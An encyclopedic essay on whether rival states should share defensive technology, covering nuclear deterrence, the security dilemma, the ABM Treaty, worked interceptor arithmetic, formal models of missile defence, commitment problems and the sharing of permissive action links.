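# Sharing defensive technology between rivals: missile defence, joint monitoring and AI

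## Why one state's defences can alarm another

Sharing defensive technology between rivals means giving an adversary access to a system that protects against attack, or running that system jointly. Most proposals concern missile defence, the sensors and interceptors meant to destroy missiles or warheads in flight. More recent ones concern AI software that finds security flaws. States normally keep their best defences to themselves, but the idea of sharing them arose because, under nuclear deterrence, one country's defences can look to its rival like preparation for an attack.

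### Deterrence and strategic stability

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever found a way to stop a large nuclear attack, so each tried to deter one by making sure it could retaliate. Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defense, said in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) that deterrence required the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". He called this ability assured destruction. A state's second-strike force consists of the weapons that would survive an attack and carry out the retaliation. McNamara used the term first-strike capability to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's second-strike force, not just the ability to fire first.

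In 1967, McNamara counted 1,000 US Minuteman missile launchers underground, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that just 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. When both sides hold forces like these, neither can protect its people from the other, and both know it. This condition is called mutual vulnerability, or mutual assured destruction (MAD). In a later interview held by the National Security Archive, McNamara described it as the foundation of stable deterrence and said that people who mocked the acronym did not understand deterrence.

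In the 1967 speech, McNamara said that planners must assume the worst plausible case about a rival's capabilities and intentions. He doubted that the Soviet Union was seeking a first-strike capability, but called the question in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would strengthen its retaliatory forces as necessary whatever Soviet leaders intended. A government that plans this way will respond to a rival's defences even if it is unsure whether they would work or whether the rival means harm.

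Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by building up its forces in peacetime. The closest thing to an official definition is a US-Soviet joint statement from June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on competition over advanced AI, call it the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. In the statement, the two governments said they would seek agreements that made forces more survivable, removed incentives for a nuclear first strike and put strategic offences and defences into "an appropriate relationship".

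Some of those aims concern first-strike stability, the condition in which neither side does much better in a crisis by attacking first than by waiting. For example, the two governments promised to reduce the concentration of warheads on individual missiles. A missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two warheads. Other provisions concern arms-race stability, the condition in which neither side feels compelled to add weapons in response to the other. Each January, the governments would tell each other what changes they planned to make to their strategic arsenals that year. They did not agree on the appropriate relationship between offence and defence, and sent that question back to their negotiators in Geneva.

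### The security dilemma

Rivals can end up in an arms race that neither wants, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the best-known account of how this happens. Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade. Even a government that is content with things as they are cannot bind its successors, so its neighbours have to look at what its forces could do.

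Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, which he split into separate questions about money and timing.

The money question, which bears mostly on arms-race stability, is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose the answer is 50 cents. If the rival adds $100 million, the state responds with $50 million, the rival responds with $25 million, and so on, until they have spent about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar costs two dollars, each response is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. The timing question, which bears mostly on first-strike stability, is whether it is better to attack or to wait, given the forces already in place. A state whose missiles sit unprotected in the open has an incentive to use them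 early, since they may not survive to be used later.

Jervis's other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Where they can, a peaceful state can arm itself in a way that an aggressor would not, its neighbours get warning when somebody starts buying the other kind of weapon, and a treaty can ban that kind outright. Fortifications are the clearest case of a defensive weapon because they cannot move. Most weapons are less clear. Combining the two variables gave Jervis four possible worlds:

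| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be secure enough |
| Offensive and defensive forces differ | No security dilemma; aggression is possible, but with warning | Doubly stable |

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) dispute the claim that every further shift towards the offence makes matters worse. They modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As the advantage shifted towards the offence, the states' welfare fell and then recovered, in a U shape. The states still did best when the defence had a strong advantage, because attacks were then hard and deterring them was cheap.

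### Where missile defence fits

Nuclear weapons upset the ordinary meaning of offence and defence. Jervis took it as generally agreed that no state could defend itself against a nuclear attack, but he thought that when both sides had secure second-strike forces, the results were much the same as when the defence had a strong advantage. These forces were cheap (the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack), both sides could have them at once, neither had to react quickly when the other added weapons, and neither gained by striking first.

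When rivals rely on deterrence, the dangerous weapons are the ones that would let a state escape retaliation. As Jervis wrote, "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense." A state that could protect its cities could use threats to change the status quo, because its population would no longer be held hostage. He therefore classed city defences as predominantly offensive, but warning systems and hardened missile silos as purely defensive, because they do not make a first strike easier.

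A missile shield that does little except defend on its own can become threatening when its owner also has a force able to strike first. If a state can intercept 100 warheads and its rival has 1,000, the shield is nearly worthless against a first strike by the rival, because 900 warheads get through. But if the state attacks first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, it can intercept all 100 that remain. Jervis found a conventional parallel in the 1973 war, when Egypt could not have attacked Israel without air defences to cover the battlefield.

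A rival also cannot determine what a missile defence is for by inspecting the interceptors. The anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems of the 1960s consisted of large radars and nuclear-armed interceptors. *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, explains that they could provide "area defense" of cities or "point defense" of missile silos. Some arms controllers in Jervis's day opposed ABMs around cities but favoured them around missile fields, where they would protect a second-strike force. A rival can therefore infer something from where the defences are located, but a radar network built for a few sites may also serve as the start of a larger system, and a planner who must assume the worst will treat it as one.

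How much a rival should worry about a missile shield depends on where it bases its own weapons. An attacker would have to find the rival's submarines before a shield could help against the missiles they carry, and Jervis thought finding them was the hardest problem for any state that wanted to protect its cities from nuclear retaliation. A rival that relies on missiles in fixed silos has more reason for alarm.

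### Glassboro and the ABM Treaty

The superpowers first debated this in 1967, when the Soviet Union was deploying an ABM system and President Lyndon Johnson, who wanted talks, was holding back full development of an American one. British ministers had already put the American case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in London that February. The U.S. State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes on the British record of his answer.

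Kosygin objected on moral grounds. As he understood the Americans, they saw no point in building defences because offensive weapons were cheaper, and he asked what sort of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said that a country that built ABMs without adding to its offensive weapons was concerned with defence, and that if every country could perfect such systems, nuclear war would be neutralised and mankind could live in peace. He also expected any money saved on ABMs to go into offensive weapons.

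According to the notes, Kosygin told the British that he fully understood how one side's defences led the other to add new offensive weapons. But he saw no sense in halting defences while the weapons they were meant to stop kept multiplying, and he wanted a programme for giving up nuclear weapons altogether.

Johnson and Premier Kosygin met that June at Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, McNamara urged Kosygin over lunch on 23 June to accept limits on both offensive and defensive nuclear arms. Kosygin thought McNamara was proposing a ban on defences alone, and said he would agree if the Americans considered the whole arms race together. That afternoon he was still shocked by an earlier speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. According to Time's *Foreign Relations*,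 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied more plainly that the Soviets needed ABMs for protection against American missiles.

Two days later the leaders went over the same ground. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Johnson asks twice when and where McNamara can meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin again refuses to discuss defensive systems only, Johnson again says he means both offensive and defensive systems, and Kosygin answers that talk of smaller military budgets is academic while the war in Vietnam continues. The setting of the first discussion had not helped. In an August 1967 record at the National Security Archive (1967), a Soviet official says privately that Johnson should not have asked McNamara to speak before so many people. The American he was talking to added that lunch had broken up before McNamara finished.

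McNamara made the argument publicly in September, in the same San Francisco speech. The University of Toronto Library's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* quotes him as saying that if the United States deployed a heavy ABM system, the Soviets would have a strong motive to "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage". He called this the action-reaction phenomenon. He then announced that the United States would build an ABM system anyway. The press report *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* described it as a "thin" system, costing $5 billion and aimed at China's rudimentary arsenal. The same difficulty has recurred many times since. A state may have good reason to want a small shield against a third country, but its main rival still has to wonder how large the shield will grow.

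Politics then delayed the talks. According to the U.S. State Department, Soviet leaders tied them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968, on the eve of an announcement of formal talks, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and formal negotiations did not open until November 1969. McNamara said in his interview that the eventual agreement came about because the Americans proved to the Soviets that limits on offensive forces could not last without limits on defensive ones. He explained that a country that needs 1,000 missiles for a second strike needs more once its rival builds a defence. He was judging his own argument, so his account may be biased. Still, the agreement covered both offence and defence, as Kosygin had asked.

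President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, along with an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty barred both countries from building a nationwide missile defence or laying the groundwork for one. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, where it shut down the defences in 1976. The two countries also agreed not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and not to transfer ABM systems to other states. Jervis cited the treaty as one of the rare cases in which rivals had banned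 a weapon because it was useful for attacking.

Either party could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty hindered protection against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the United States withdrew in June 2002. Russian officials have since argued that the withdrawal forced Russia to develop more and newer weapons, including hypersonic ones. Tierney and Hickey (2021), in *Missile Defense Is Not a Substitute for Arms Control*, treat this claim with some caution because they think American plans could not conceivably threaten Russia's deterrent, and that missile defence may partly be a convenient excuse for Moscow to refuse other concessions. They also consider Russian and Chinese worries about future expansion legitimate. McNamara's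 argument would predict Russia's build-up, but a government that wanted new missiles for other reasons would also have reason to blame the withdrawal.

### Five choices for a state with a promising defence

A state can keep a missile defence to itself. It then has whatever protection the system gives, but it should expect its rival to respond with decoys, extra warheads or attacks on the sensors. It can also limit the defence by treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. That gives the rival less reason to build countermeasures, but the state gives up protection it might want against others.

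The remaining choices involve cooperating with the rival. Tierney and Hickey mention analysts who believe that developing missile defences with an adversary could reduce the danger of an arms race, but cooperation covers very different arrangements. With information sharing, the state gives its rival data, such as launch warnings, and keeps the system that produced them. The state gives up little and may prevent a false alarm, but the rival's missiles remain as exposed to the interceptors as before. With technology sharing, the state hands over designs, components or a working system, which the rival then operates alone. This gives the rival its own protection, but also lets it study closely how the defence works and how to beat it.

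Under joint control, the system operates only under rules or decisions that both rivals share. This addresses the fear of a first strike most directly, because neither side could attack the other and then use the system to block retaliation. It also requires the biggest concession from the state that built the defence, which would have to give its most likely enemy a say in whether the system works when it is needed.

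## What happens when both sides have the same defence

If a defence alarms a rival because only one side has it, giving the rival the same defence should remove the alarm. This idea is older than missiles. Jervis quotes a British memorandum of 1903, according to which railways built by both sides would neutralise each other.

John Pike opposed President Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans. In *Star Wars*, a debate printed in 1986, he said that if both sides had leaky defences, whichever struck first could significantly limit the damage from retaliation. The critic Lionel Abel replied that he could understand an inequality if one side's leaky defence was better than the other's, but not simply because both sides had leaky defences. Pike disagreed. Each man is right in some cases, which can be identified with some arithmetic.

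### An illustrative exchange

In this invented example, two countries each have 500 missiles with two warheads apiece. One attacks by firing one warhead at each of the other's missiles. It destroys 80 per cent of the missiles its warheads reach, and keeps its other 500 warheads to use against the rest of the country. The victim has 100 missiles left, which carry 200 warheads. If both sides then fire everything they have left, 200 warheads land on the attacker and 500 on the victim.

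Now give each side 180 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. The result depends on where the interceptors are.

| Defence on each side | Warheads that land on the attacker | Warheads that land on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 500 |
| 180 interceptors around cities | 20 | 320 |
| 180 interceptors around missile fields | 488 | 500 |
| 180 around missile fields and 180 around cities | 308 | 320 |
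| 500 interceptors around cities | 0 | 0 |

City interceptors don't protect the victim's missiles, so the first strike works as well as before and 200 of the victim's warheads survive it. Each country's interceptors stop 180 warheads, but the attacker faces only those 200, while the victim faces 500. The same equipment is therefore far more useful to the country that shoots first.

The gap between the two countries is 300 warheads in either case, but the first few hundred warheads do most of the damage because they fall on the largest cities. A country hit by 200 would be wrecked, and its leaders would gain little from knowing that the enemy was hit by 500. A country hit by 20 would suffer the worst day in its history but might still function, while one hit by 320 would not. A government that believes war is coming therefore now has much more reason to strike first.

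The same 180 interceptors have nearly the opposite effect when they are placed around missile fields. They stop 180 of the 500 incoming warheads, the remaining 320 destroy 256 missiles, and 244 missiles survive with 488 warheads. The attacker suffers almost as much as the victim and gains almost nothing by starting the war. Once the missile fields have this protection, adding 180 interceptors around each side's cities is also fairly harmless, because 308 warheads then reach the attacker's cities and 320 reach the victim's. Abel's intuition therefore holds only when the retaliatory forces are safe.

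City defences also affect what each side builds in peacetime. Suppose each government wants to be able to land 200 warheads after absorbing a first strike, as it could before. It now needs 380 surviving warheads to get 200 past the other side's 180 interceptors. At two warheads per missile, that is 190 missiles. Only a fifth of missiles survive a first strike, so each side must start with 950 missiles and 1,900 warheads, up from 1,000 warheads. After both sides build up, an attacker is still hit by 200 warheads, but it now holds 950 warheads in reserve, and 770 of those land on the victim. Each country has paid for 180 interceptors and 900 more warheads, and a war would do more damage than before.

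Instead of building more missiles, a country could make its existing ones harder to destroy. If it moved enough of them to submarines or mobile launchers that 38 per cent survived a first strike instead of 20 per cent, it could land its 200 warheads without adding any. This would make a first strike less attractive to its rival, whereas simply adding warheads would not. The harm done by equal city defences therefore depends partly on which response the two sides choose.

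### When the shields are nearly perfect

It might seem that the trouble comes from having too few interceptors. If each side has 500 around its cities, the attacker's interceptors stop all 200 retaliatory warheads, the victim's stop all 500 in the attacker's reserve, and nobody gains by going first. (An attacker that ignored the missile fields and fired all 1,000 warheads at cities would still get 500 through, but it would receive as many in return.)

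But suppose one country learns to defeat half of the other's interceptors, perhaps with a better decoy. If it attacks, it lands 250 warheads on its rival and suffers none in return. This one advance has taken it from equality to complete dominance. Without defences, 250 extra warheads would have made little difference. The attacker could have landed 750 instead of 500, but it would still have suffered 200 in return.

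The political scientist Charles Glaser made this argument in his 1984 article "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad". He held that a world of near-perfect defences would be less robust than mutual vulnerability, because a small improvement in one side's ability to penetrate the other's shield could have very large effects. Knowing this, each side would compete hard to find such an improvement and to guard against one. The example supports him, but it also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the size of the offensive forces. If each country had cut its arsenal to 100 warheads before building 500 interceptors, a decoy that defeated half of the interceptors would not have let any warheads through.

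If both sides operate the same design, each can look for flaws in the other's shield by studying its own. A government that found a flaw would have every reason to keep it secret, so neither could be sure that the other had not already found one. Sharing the technology makes the defences equal at first, but it also gives each side a very good way to gain an advantage.

### Nitze's two tests

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars, was a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. Paul Nitze, Reagan's most experienced arms-control adviser, wanted to show how it could fit with arms reductions. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on his February 1985 speech in Philadelphia quotes a three-phase plan. For ten years the United States would seek radical cuts in offensive nuclear arms. Non-nuclear defences would then play a larger part in preventing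 war, during a transition that might end with the elimination of nuclear weapons. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze was trying to connect Reagan's romantic vision of a world without nuclear weapons to something more achievable.

Nitze set two conditions for any defence. It had to be able to survive an attack, and adding more of it had to cost less than adding the offence needed to defeat it.

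According to Time, his reason for the survivability condition was that defences unable to withstand a pre-emptive attack would themselves be tempting targets. In the example, suppose an attacker can blind the victim's city defences by using ten warheads against their radars. The attacker is still hit by only 20 warheads, since its own radars are intact, but the number that land on the victim rises from 320 to 490. Fragile radars also undermine the more benign arrangement, in which the defences protect missile fields. If ten warheads can blind those defences, all 500 warheads aimed at the missiles get through, 100 missiles survive, and the attacker is again hit by 200 warheads.

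Nitze's cost condition applies Jervis's question about money to missiles. Supporters and critics of SDI disagreed from the start about whether it could meet the condition. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) describes the critics' view that maintaining the system would always cost much more than Moscow would have to spend to counter it, and argues against that view.

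The example suggests that the answer depends on whether the rival is retaliating or striking first. To restore its retaliation against 180 city interceptors, a country needs 900 extra warheads, or five for each interceptor, because four out of five will be destroyed before launch. A country planning to strike first needs only one extra warhead for each interceptor, because none of its missiles have been attacked. Suppose that a warhead and its share of a missile cost $10 million and an interceptor costs $30 million. A rival that wants to be able to retaliate must then spend $50 million to offset each interceptor, so the defence passes Nitze's test. A rival that plans to strike first needs to spend only $10 million, so the defence fails. At these costs, the defence would be a good buy for a country that planned to strike first, because it would face only retaliation, but a poor buy for any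 other country.

This gap would close if nearly all of a country's missiles could survive an attack. The country would then need about one extra warhead per interceptor in either case, and the cost test would mean the same thing for both sides. Nitze's survivability condition applied to the defences, but the survivability of the offensive forces matters at least as much.

### What the formal models add

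Game theorists have reached different conclusions about equal defences, largely because they make different assumptions about what a first strike can do. Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars*, come closest to confirming that equal defences cancel out. They modelled two countries that choose in every period whether to attack and how hard. In any one period each country gains by attacking, as in the prisoners' dilemma, but fear of punishment in the next period keeps the peace if both care enough about the future.

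If two countries have equally good shields, the shields don't change how much each country must care about the future for peace to hold. When each shield blocks a share *k* of an attack, the gain from a surprise attack and the loss from the punishment that follows are both multiplied by (1 − *k*)², so *k* drops out of the comparison. If only one country has a shield, or one shield is better, the country with the better shield is more tempted to strike first and must care more about the future for peace to hold.

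In this model, however, an attack never destroys the enemy's weapons, so only the shield weakens the retaliation, no matter who fired first. Equal defences would be harmless in the worked example too under that assumption, because the danger there comes from the 400 missiles destroyed on the ground. Giacomello and Lambertini's result therefore applies fairly well to rivals that keep their weapons on hidden submarines, but poorly to rivals with vulnerable silos.

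Brams (1987), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Rational, and Will Star Wars Help?*, started from the game of Chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. He let each player choose a level of pre-emption, and a level of retaliation in case the other pre-empted. Without defences, threats to retaliate could always stabilise the peaceful outcome. In his Star Wars Game, each side's defences limited how much the other could pre-empt or retaliate. Mutual pre-emption then became an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its choice while the other still attacked.

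This corresponds to the city-defence case, where the victim can threaten any retaliation but can land only 20 warheads. Brams thought the danger was greatest when the defences were unbalanced, so sharing might still help. Giacomello and Lambertini list later work by Brams and Marc Kilgour among the studies that find shields destabilising.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asked how missile defence changes behaviour in a crisis before either side has decided to attack. He drew on Thomas Schelling's idea of brinkmanship. Two nuclear states cannot credibly threaten to destroy each other on purpose, but they can take steps that raise the risk of events getting out of control. The crisis ends when one side finds the risk too high and backs down, or when disaster happens.

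Powell defined a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept in order to prevail. Let *w* be the value of prevailing, *s* the cost of submitting and *d* the cost of a nuclear strike. Running a risk *r* is worthwhile if *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* is at least as good as −*s*, so the largest acceptable risk is

*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

A missile defence of effectiveness *e* reduces the expected cost of a strike to (1 − *e*)*d*, and the state then behaves as if its resolve were

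*R*(*e*) = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + (1 − *e*)*d*).

For example, if prevailing is worth 1, submitting is worth −1 and a nuclear strike is worth −19, resolve without a defence is 10 per cent. A defence raises resolve, but most of the increase comes when the defence is already very good. Resolve is 19 per cent with a defence that is 50 per cent effective, 42 per cent with one that is 80 per cent effective and 69 per cent with one that is 90 per cent effective.

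States usually run much less risk than this, because going further makes the other side only somewhat more likely to give in. In one of Powell's cases, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent ran a risk of about 1.5 per cent. The most important factor is whether both sides know which of them is more resolute. If they do, the less resolute side gives way at once and there is no crisis.

Powell applied this to a confrontation between the United States, with a defence, and a small nuclear state without one. Suppose the small state clearly cares more about the outcome. Without a defence, the United States does not push hard and the risk is low. As its defence improves, it pushes harder, it becomes less clear which side is more resolved, and the chance of a nuclear attack rises. That chance falls below its original level only when the defence is virtually flawless. Even the chance that a warhead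 gets past the defence and reaches the United States rises at first, and falls only when the defence is very effective. For comparison, Powell cited a reported design requirement of 95 per cent effectiveness against a small attack, and an estimate by William Perry, a former defence secretary, of 80 to 90 per cent on the test range and much less in operation.

In Powell's model, a shield raises the risk of being hit even though leaders know exactly how good it is. They are still better off with it on balance, because they prevail more often. Giacomello and Lambertini count Powell among the scholars who think shields stabilise, which is hard to reconcile with these findings.

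Powell did not study the case where both states have defences, but his formula suggests that each would act more boldly, since each would expect to suffer less if a crisis went wrong. Equal defences might leave the balance of resolve unchanged, but both governments would accept more risk before giving in.

### Whether defences discourage missile building

Supporters of missile defence dispute that rivals will build more missiles in response. Spring (2000), in *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race*, published by the Heritage Foundation, argued that missiles are worth having because their targets are vulnerable, so a poor country such as North Korea has less reason to spend money on missiles that are likely to be shot down. Spring pointed out that Soviet deliverable strategic warheads rose from roughly 2,000 in 1972, when the superpowers signed the ABM Treaty, to about 12,000 in 1990.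 He thought the lack of defences had encouraged the Soviet Union to seek a first-strike capability. He added that China began modernising its missiles in the 1980s, when the United States had no national missile defence.

The Soviet Union threatened to respond to SDI with more missiles. Chapline (1986), a physicist who supported SDI, argued that this response would make sense only if the United States could not cancel it by slightly increasing its defences. The worked example gives him some support, since a country trying to restore its ability to retaliate needs five warheads for each interceptor and might well give up. But it would then have lost its deterrent, and would have to worry about that in every later crisis.

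The historical evidence is weaker than Spring suggests. The 1972 interim agreement limited missile launchers but left both sides free to put more warheads on each one, which they did. This growth shows that banning defences was not enough to stop the arms race, but it doesn't show what would have happened if both sides had also built defences.

Spring also conceded that Russia and China could gain an advantage over the Clinton administration's planned system by putting several warheads on each missile, since it would have intercepted warheads in mid-flight, after they had separated from the missile. In the worked example, a country facing 180 city interceptors could put four warheads on each of its 500 existing missiles instead of building 450 new ones. The 100 missiles that survived a first strike would carry 400 warheads, and 220 would land. But each missile would be a better target, since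 an attacker could destroy four warheads with one of its own.

Spring's answer was to add boost-phase defences, which destroy a missile soon after launch, before it can release its warheads or decoys. Putting more warheads on each missile would then not help a rival. It would have to build more missiles, which Spring thought Russia could barely afford. This is a serious reply to the problem of countermeasures, but his version relied partly on sensors, interceptors and lasers in space, so it would have to meet Nitze's test of surviving an attack on the system itself.

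Spring thought such a defence would allow the United States to cut its deployed strategic warheads from 7,763 to about 1,200, provided that it kept a modern offensive force. Russia would also have to hold no more than 1,500 deployed warheads, China no more than 100, and countries such as India, Iran, Iraq and North Korea no more than about 50 between them. He considered these limits consistent with forecasts at the time, but they assume that rivals will not respond to the defence by building up their arsenals, which is the point in dispute.

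Brookings' *Defending America*, a 2001 book by James Lindsay and Michael O'Hanlon, argues for a limited defence but warns against a hasty and ambitious one, which could disrupt joint programmes to secure Russia's nuclear materials and make Moscow and Beijing less willing to control the spread of weapons. The United States might then face more intercontinental missiles. Lindsay and O'Hanlon worry about lost cooperation as much as about an arms race, and cooperation could suffer even if Russia could not afford to match American spending.

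North Korea is a partial test of whether missile defence discourages a rival from building missiles. President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence in December 2002. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank, says North Korea has expanded its nuclear arsenal for decades and made progress on mobile intercontinental missiles, and asks whether the American system is still adequate against the kind of arsenal it was designed to stop. The defence did not discourage North Korea. Spring could fairly reply that the United States never built the boost-phase defences he had asked for, and North Korea may have wanted its missiles for many reasons.

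Trachtenberg (2026), in *Mischaracterizing U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Policy*, rejects the claim that missile defence is destabilising and supports Golden Dome, the planned shield for the whole United States. He also disputes the common claim that American deterrence relies on deliberately targeting cities. If he is right about targeting, American planners may care more about which military sites survive than about how many warheads land on cities. Rivals would still have to consider how many of their own weapons would get through the shield after an American attack.

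### The transition and the commitment problem

Even if two well-defended countries would be safer than two undefended ones, they still have to go through the transition. Suppose both sides in the worked example add city interceptors at exactly the same pace.

| Interceptors around each side's cities | Warheads that land on the attacker | Warheads that land on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 500 |
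| 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 200 | 0 | 300 |
| 300 | 0 | 200 |
| 400 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 |

When each side has from 200 to just under 500 interceptors, a country can escape unharmed, but only by striking first. This is true even if the two sides have equal numbers at every step. A crisis during those years would be more dangerous than one before the programme began or after it ended.

The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* expected the transition to take several decades and proceed in stages. In the early stages the United States would still need its offensive weapons to deter the Soviet Union from trying to prevent the deployment of defences, so defences for those weapons might have to come first. The figures in the example support that order. With 180 interceptors around each side's missile fields, 488 retaliatory warheads survive, and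 both sides can then build up their city defences together without giving an attacker more than a small advantage.

In February 1985 Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, wrote in a personal note, since published by the State Department, that the central problem was explaining how emphasising SDI fitted with a policy of deep cuts in offensive arms. The Soviets were doing everything they could to argue that the two were inconsistent, and that they would have to increase their number of intercontinental missiles if SDI went ahead. Nitze's plan needed both sides to make large cuts early on, just when the Soviet Union would be wondering how many missiles it would need to get past an American shield.

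All of this assumes that the two sides build their defences at the same time. A side with a large technical lead would more naturally build its defence first and promise to share it later. Suppose country A promises to supply country B with 500 interceptors once A's own 500 are working. While A is building, B can still retaliate, so A has a strong reason to reassure it. That reason disappears once A finishes. If A then attacks, its interceptors stop all 200 of B's surviving warheads, and 500 warheads land on B. If A kept its promise, it would give up this advantage and gain nothing it does not already have.

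Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise can benefit both sides when it is made and still be worthless, because both can see that the side making it will later do better by breaking it. B has no court to appeal to, and the shield has taken away its usual means of punishing A, nuclear retaliation. Even if A's leaders are sincere, B has to consider who will govern A in fifteen years, and whether A's legislature and armed forces would agree to hand over the system.

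B therefore has reason to act while it can, and an offer meant to calm it could leave it just as afraid. It can build more missiles, look for ways to defeat the interceptors, or move its weapons somewhere safer, and in the extreme case it might attack. When A has 180 city interceptors and B has none, B is hit by 200 warheads if it strikes first and 500 if A does, and it knows its position will only get worse. Giacomello and Lambertini cite a 2006 article by Powell on how commitment problems can lead to pre-emptive attacks.

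A might keep its word anyway. It could want B's cooperation on other matters, or worry that its allies would stop trusting it if it broke one promise. It might also prefer a secure rival to a frightened one, especially if a few of B's weapons could always get through. These motives are strongest when A's lead is small or B's forces are hard to destroy. B most needs A to keep the promise when the shield works well against everything B has, but that is also when A's motives for keeping it are weakest.

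B could rely more on an arrangement that required A to give something up before its own shield was finished, while B could still retaliate, than on A's generosity after it had won. A could supply B with interceptors as it built its own, starting with defences for B's missile fields. Alternatively, the two could cut their offensive forces before either deployed a shield, or put the system under joint control from the beginning.

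## Sharing devices that prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear use

Some protective devices do not weaken a rival's deterrent. If both countries in the worked example put coded locks on their warheads, every figure in the tables stays the same, because a lock does not stop a warhead in flight or destroy a missile on the ground. The state that shares the lock also benefits directly. If a Soviet officer had fired a missile without orders, it would probably have hit the United States or one of its allies. Locks are therefore much easier to share than the missile shield that Reagan later offered Moscow, yet the United States has shared them only with some countries, and seldom in full.

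### Locks and other safety devices

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone without the code from arming it. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, a New York Times report (Sanger and Broad, 2007), describes it as essentially a switch in the firing circuit. Entering the right number starts a timer for arming and detonation. Most of these switches disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong tries, and in some weapons the disabled link then sets off a small explosion that ruins the warhead. The delicate part of the design is burying the link deep enough in the weapon that a thief cannot bypass it.

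The first American permissive action links were little more than combination locks with three-number codes. Later ones used four digits, then six, then twelve. Some later types accept a code that disables the weapon entirely, which could affect whether a foreign government would want one.

Besides PALs, which guard against unauthorised use, nuclear weapons can have devices to prevent accidental detonation in a fire, lightning strike or plane crash. In many modern warheads, a barrier surrounds the firing electronics, and a switch called a strong link stays open until it receives a specific arming signal. Other parts, called weak links, fail early in a fire, which disables the weapon before the strong link can fail. Sensors can also block arming until they detect the acceleration and free fall of a missile flight.

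Other protections are built into the explosive itself. Hecker (2026) explains in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that a weapon is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation of its high explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. Designers can also use insensitive explosives, which are hard to set off by accident. These protections are separate from locks, and a warhead may have one without the other. An engineer can describe a simple lock without describing the bomb it sits in, but one-point safety is a property of the bomb's design, so it is much harder to explain without revealing secrets.

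A lock can weaken its owner's ability to retaliate if the codes do not reach the crews in time. The American armed forces resisted permissive action links (PALs) for years, partly because they feared malfunctions in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that Strategic Air Command avoided this problem by keeping the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile, which does not directly contradict Blair's claim about how the codes were set.

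### What Washington told Moscow

President John F. Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. Many of these weapons sat on allied bases, and members of Congress worried that a host country's army might take control of them. Soviet leaders had a similar worry about West Germany.

That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks publicly at an arms-control conference in Michigan. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, since locks on American weapons could not prevent an unauthorised Soviet launch. They disclosed that the locks existed and what they were for, but did not supply a working lock or its design, so this was closer to sharing information than sharing technology.

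The United States reportedly offered more help in 1971. That September, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in which each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. Soviet engineers built their own locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure influenced them, because Soviet leaders already had good reasons to keep nuclear weapons from disobedient officers. Still, the United States gave up so little by sharing the information that even a small effect would have justified it.

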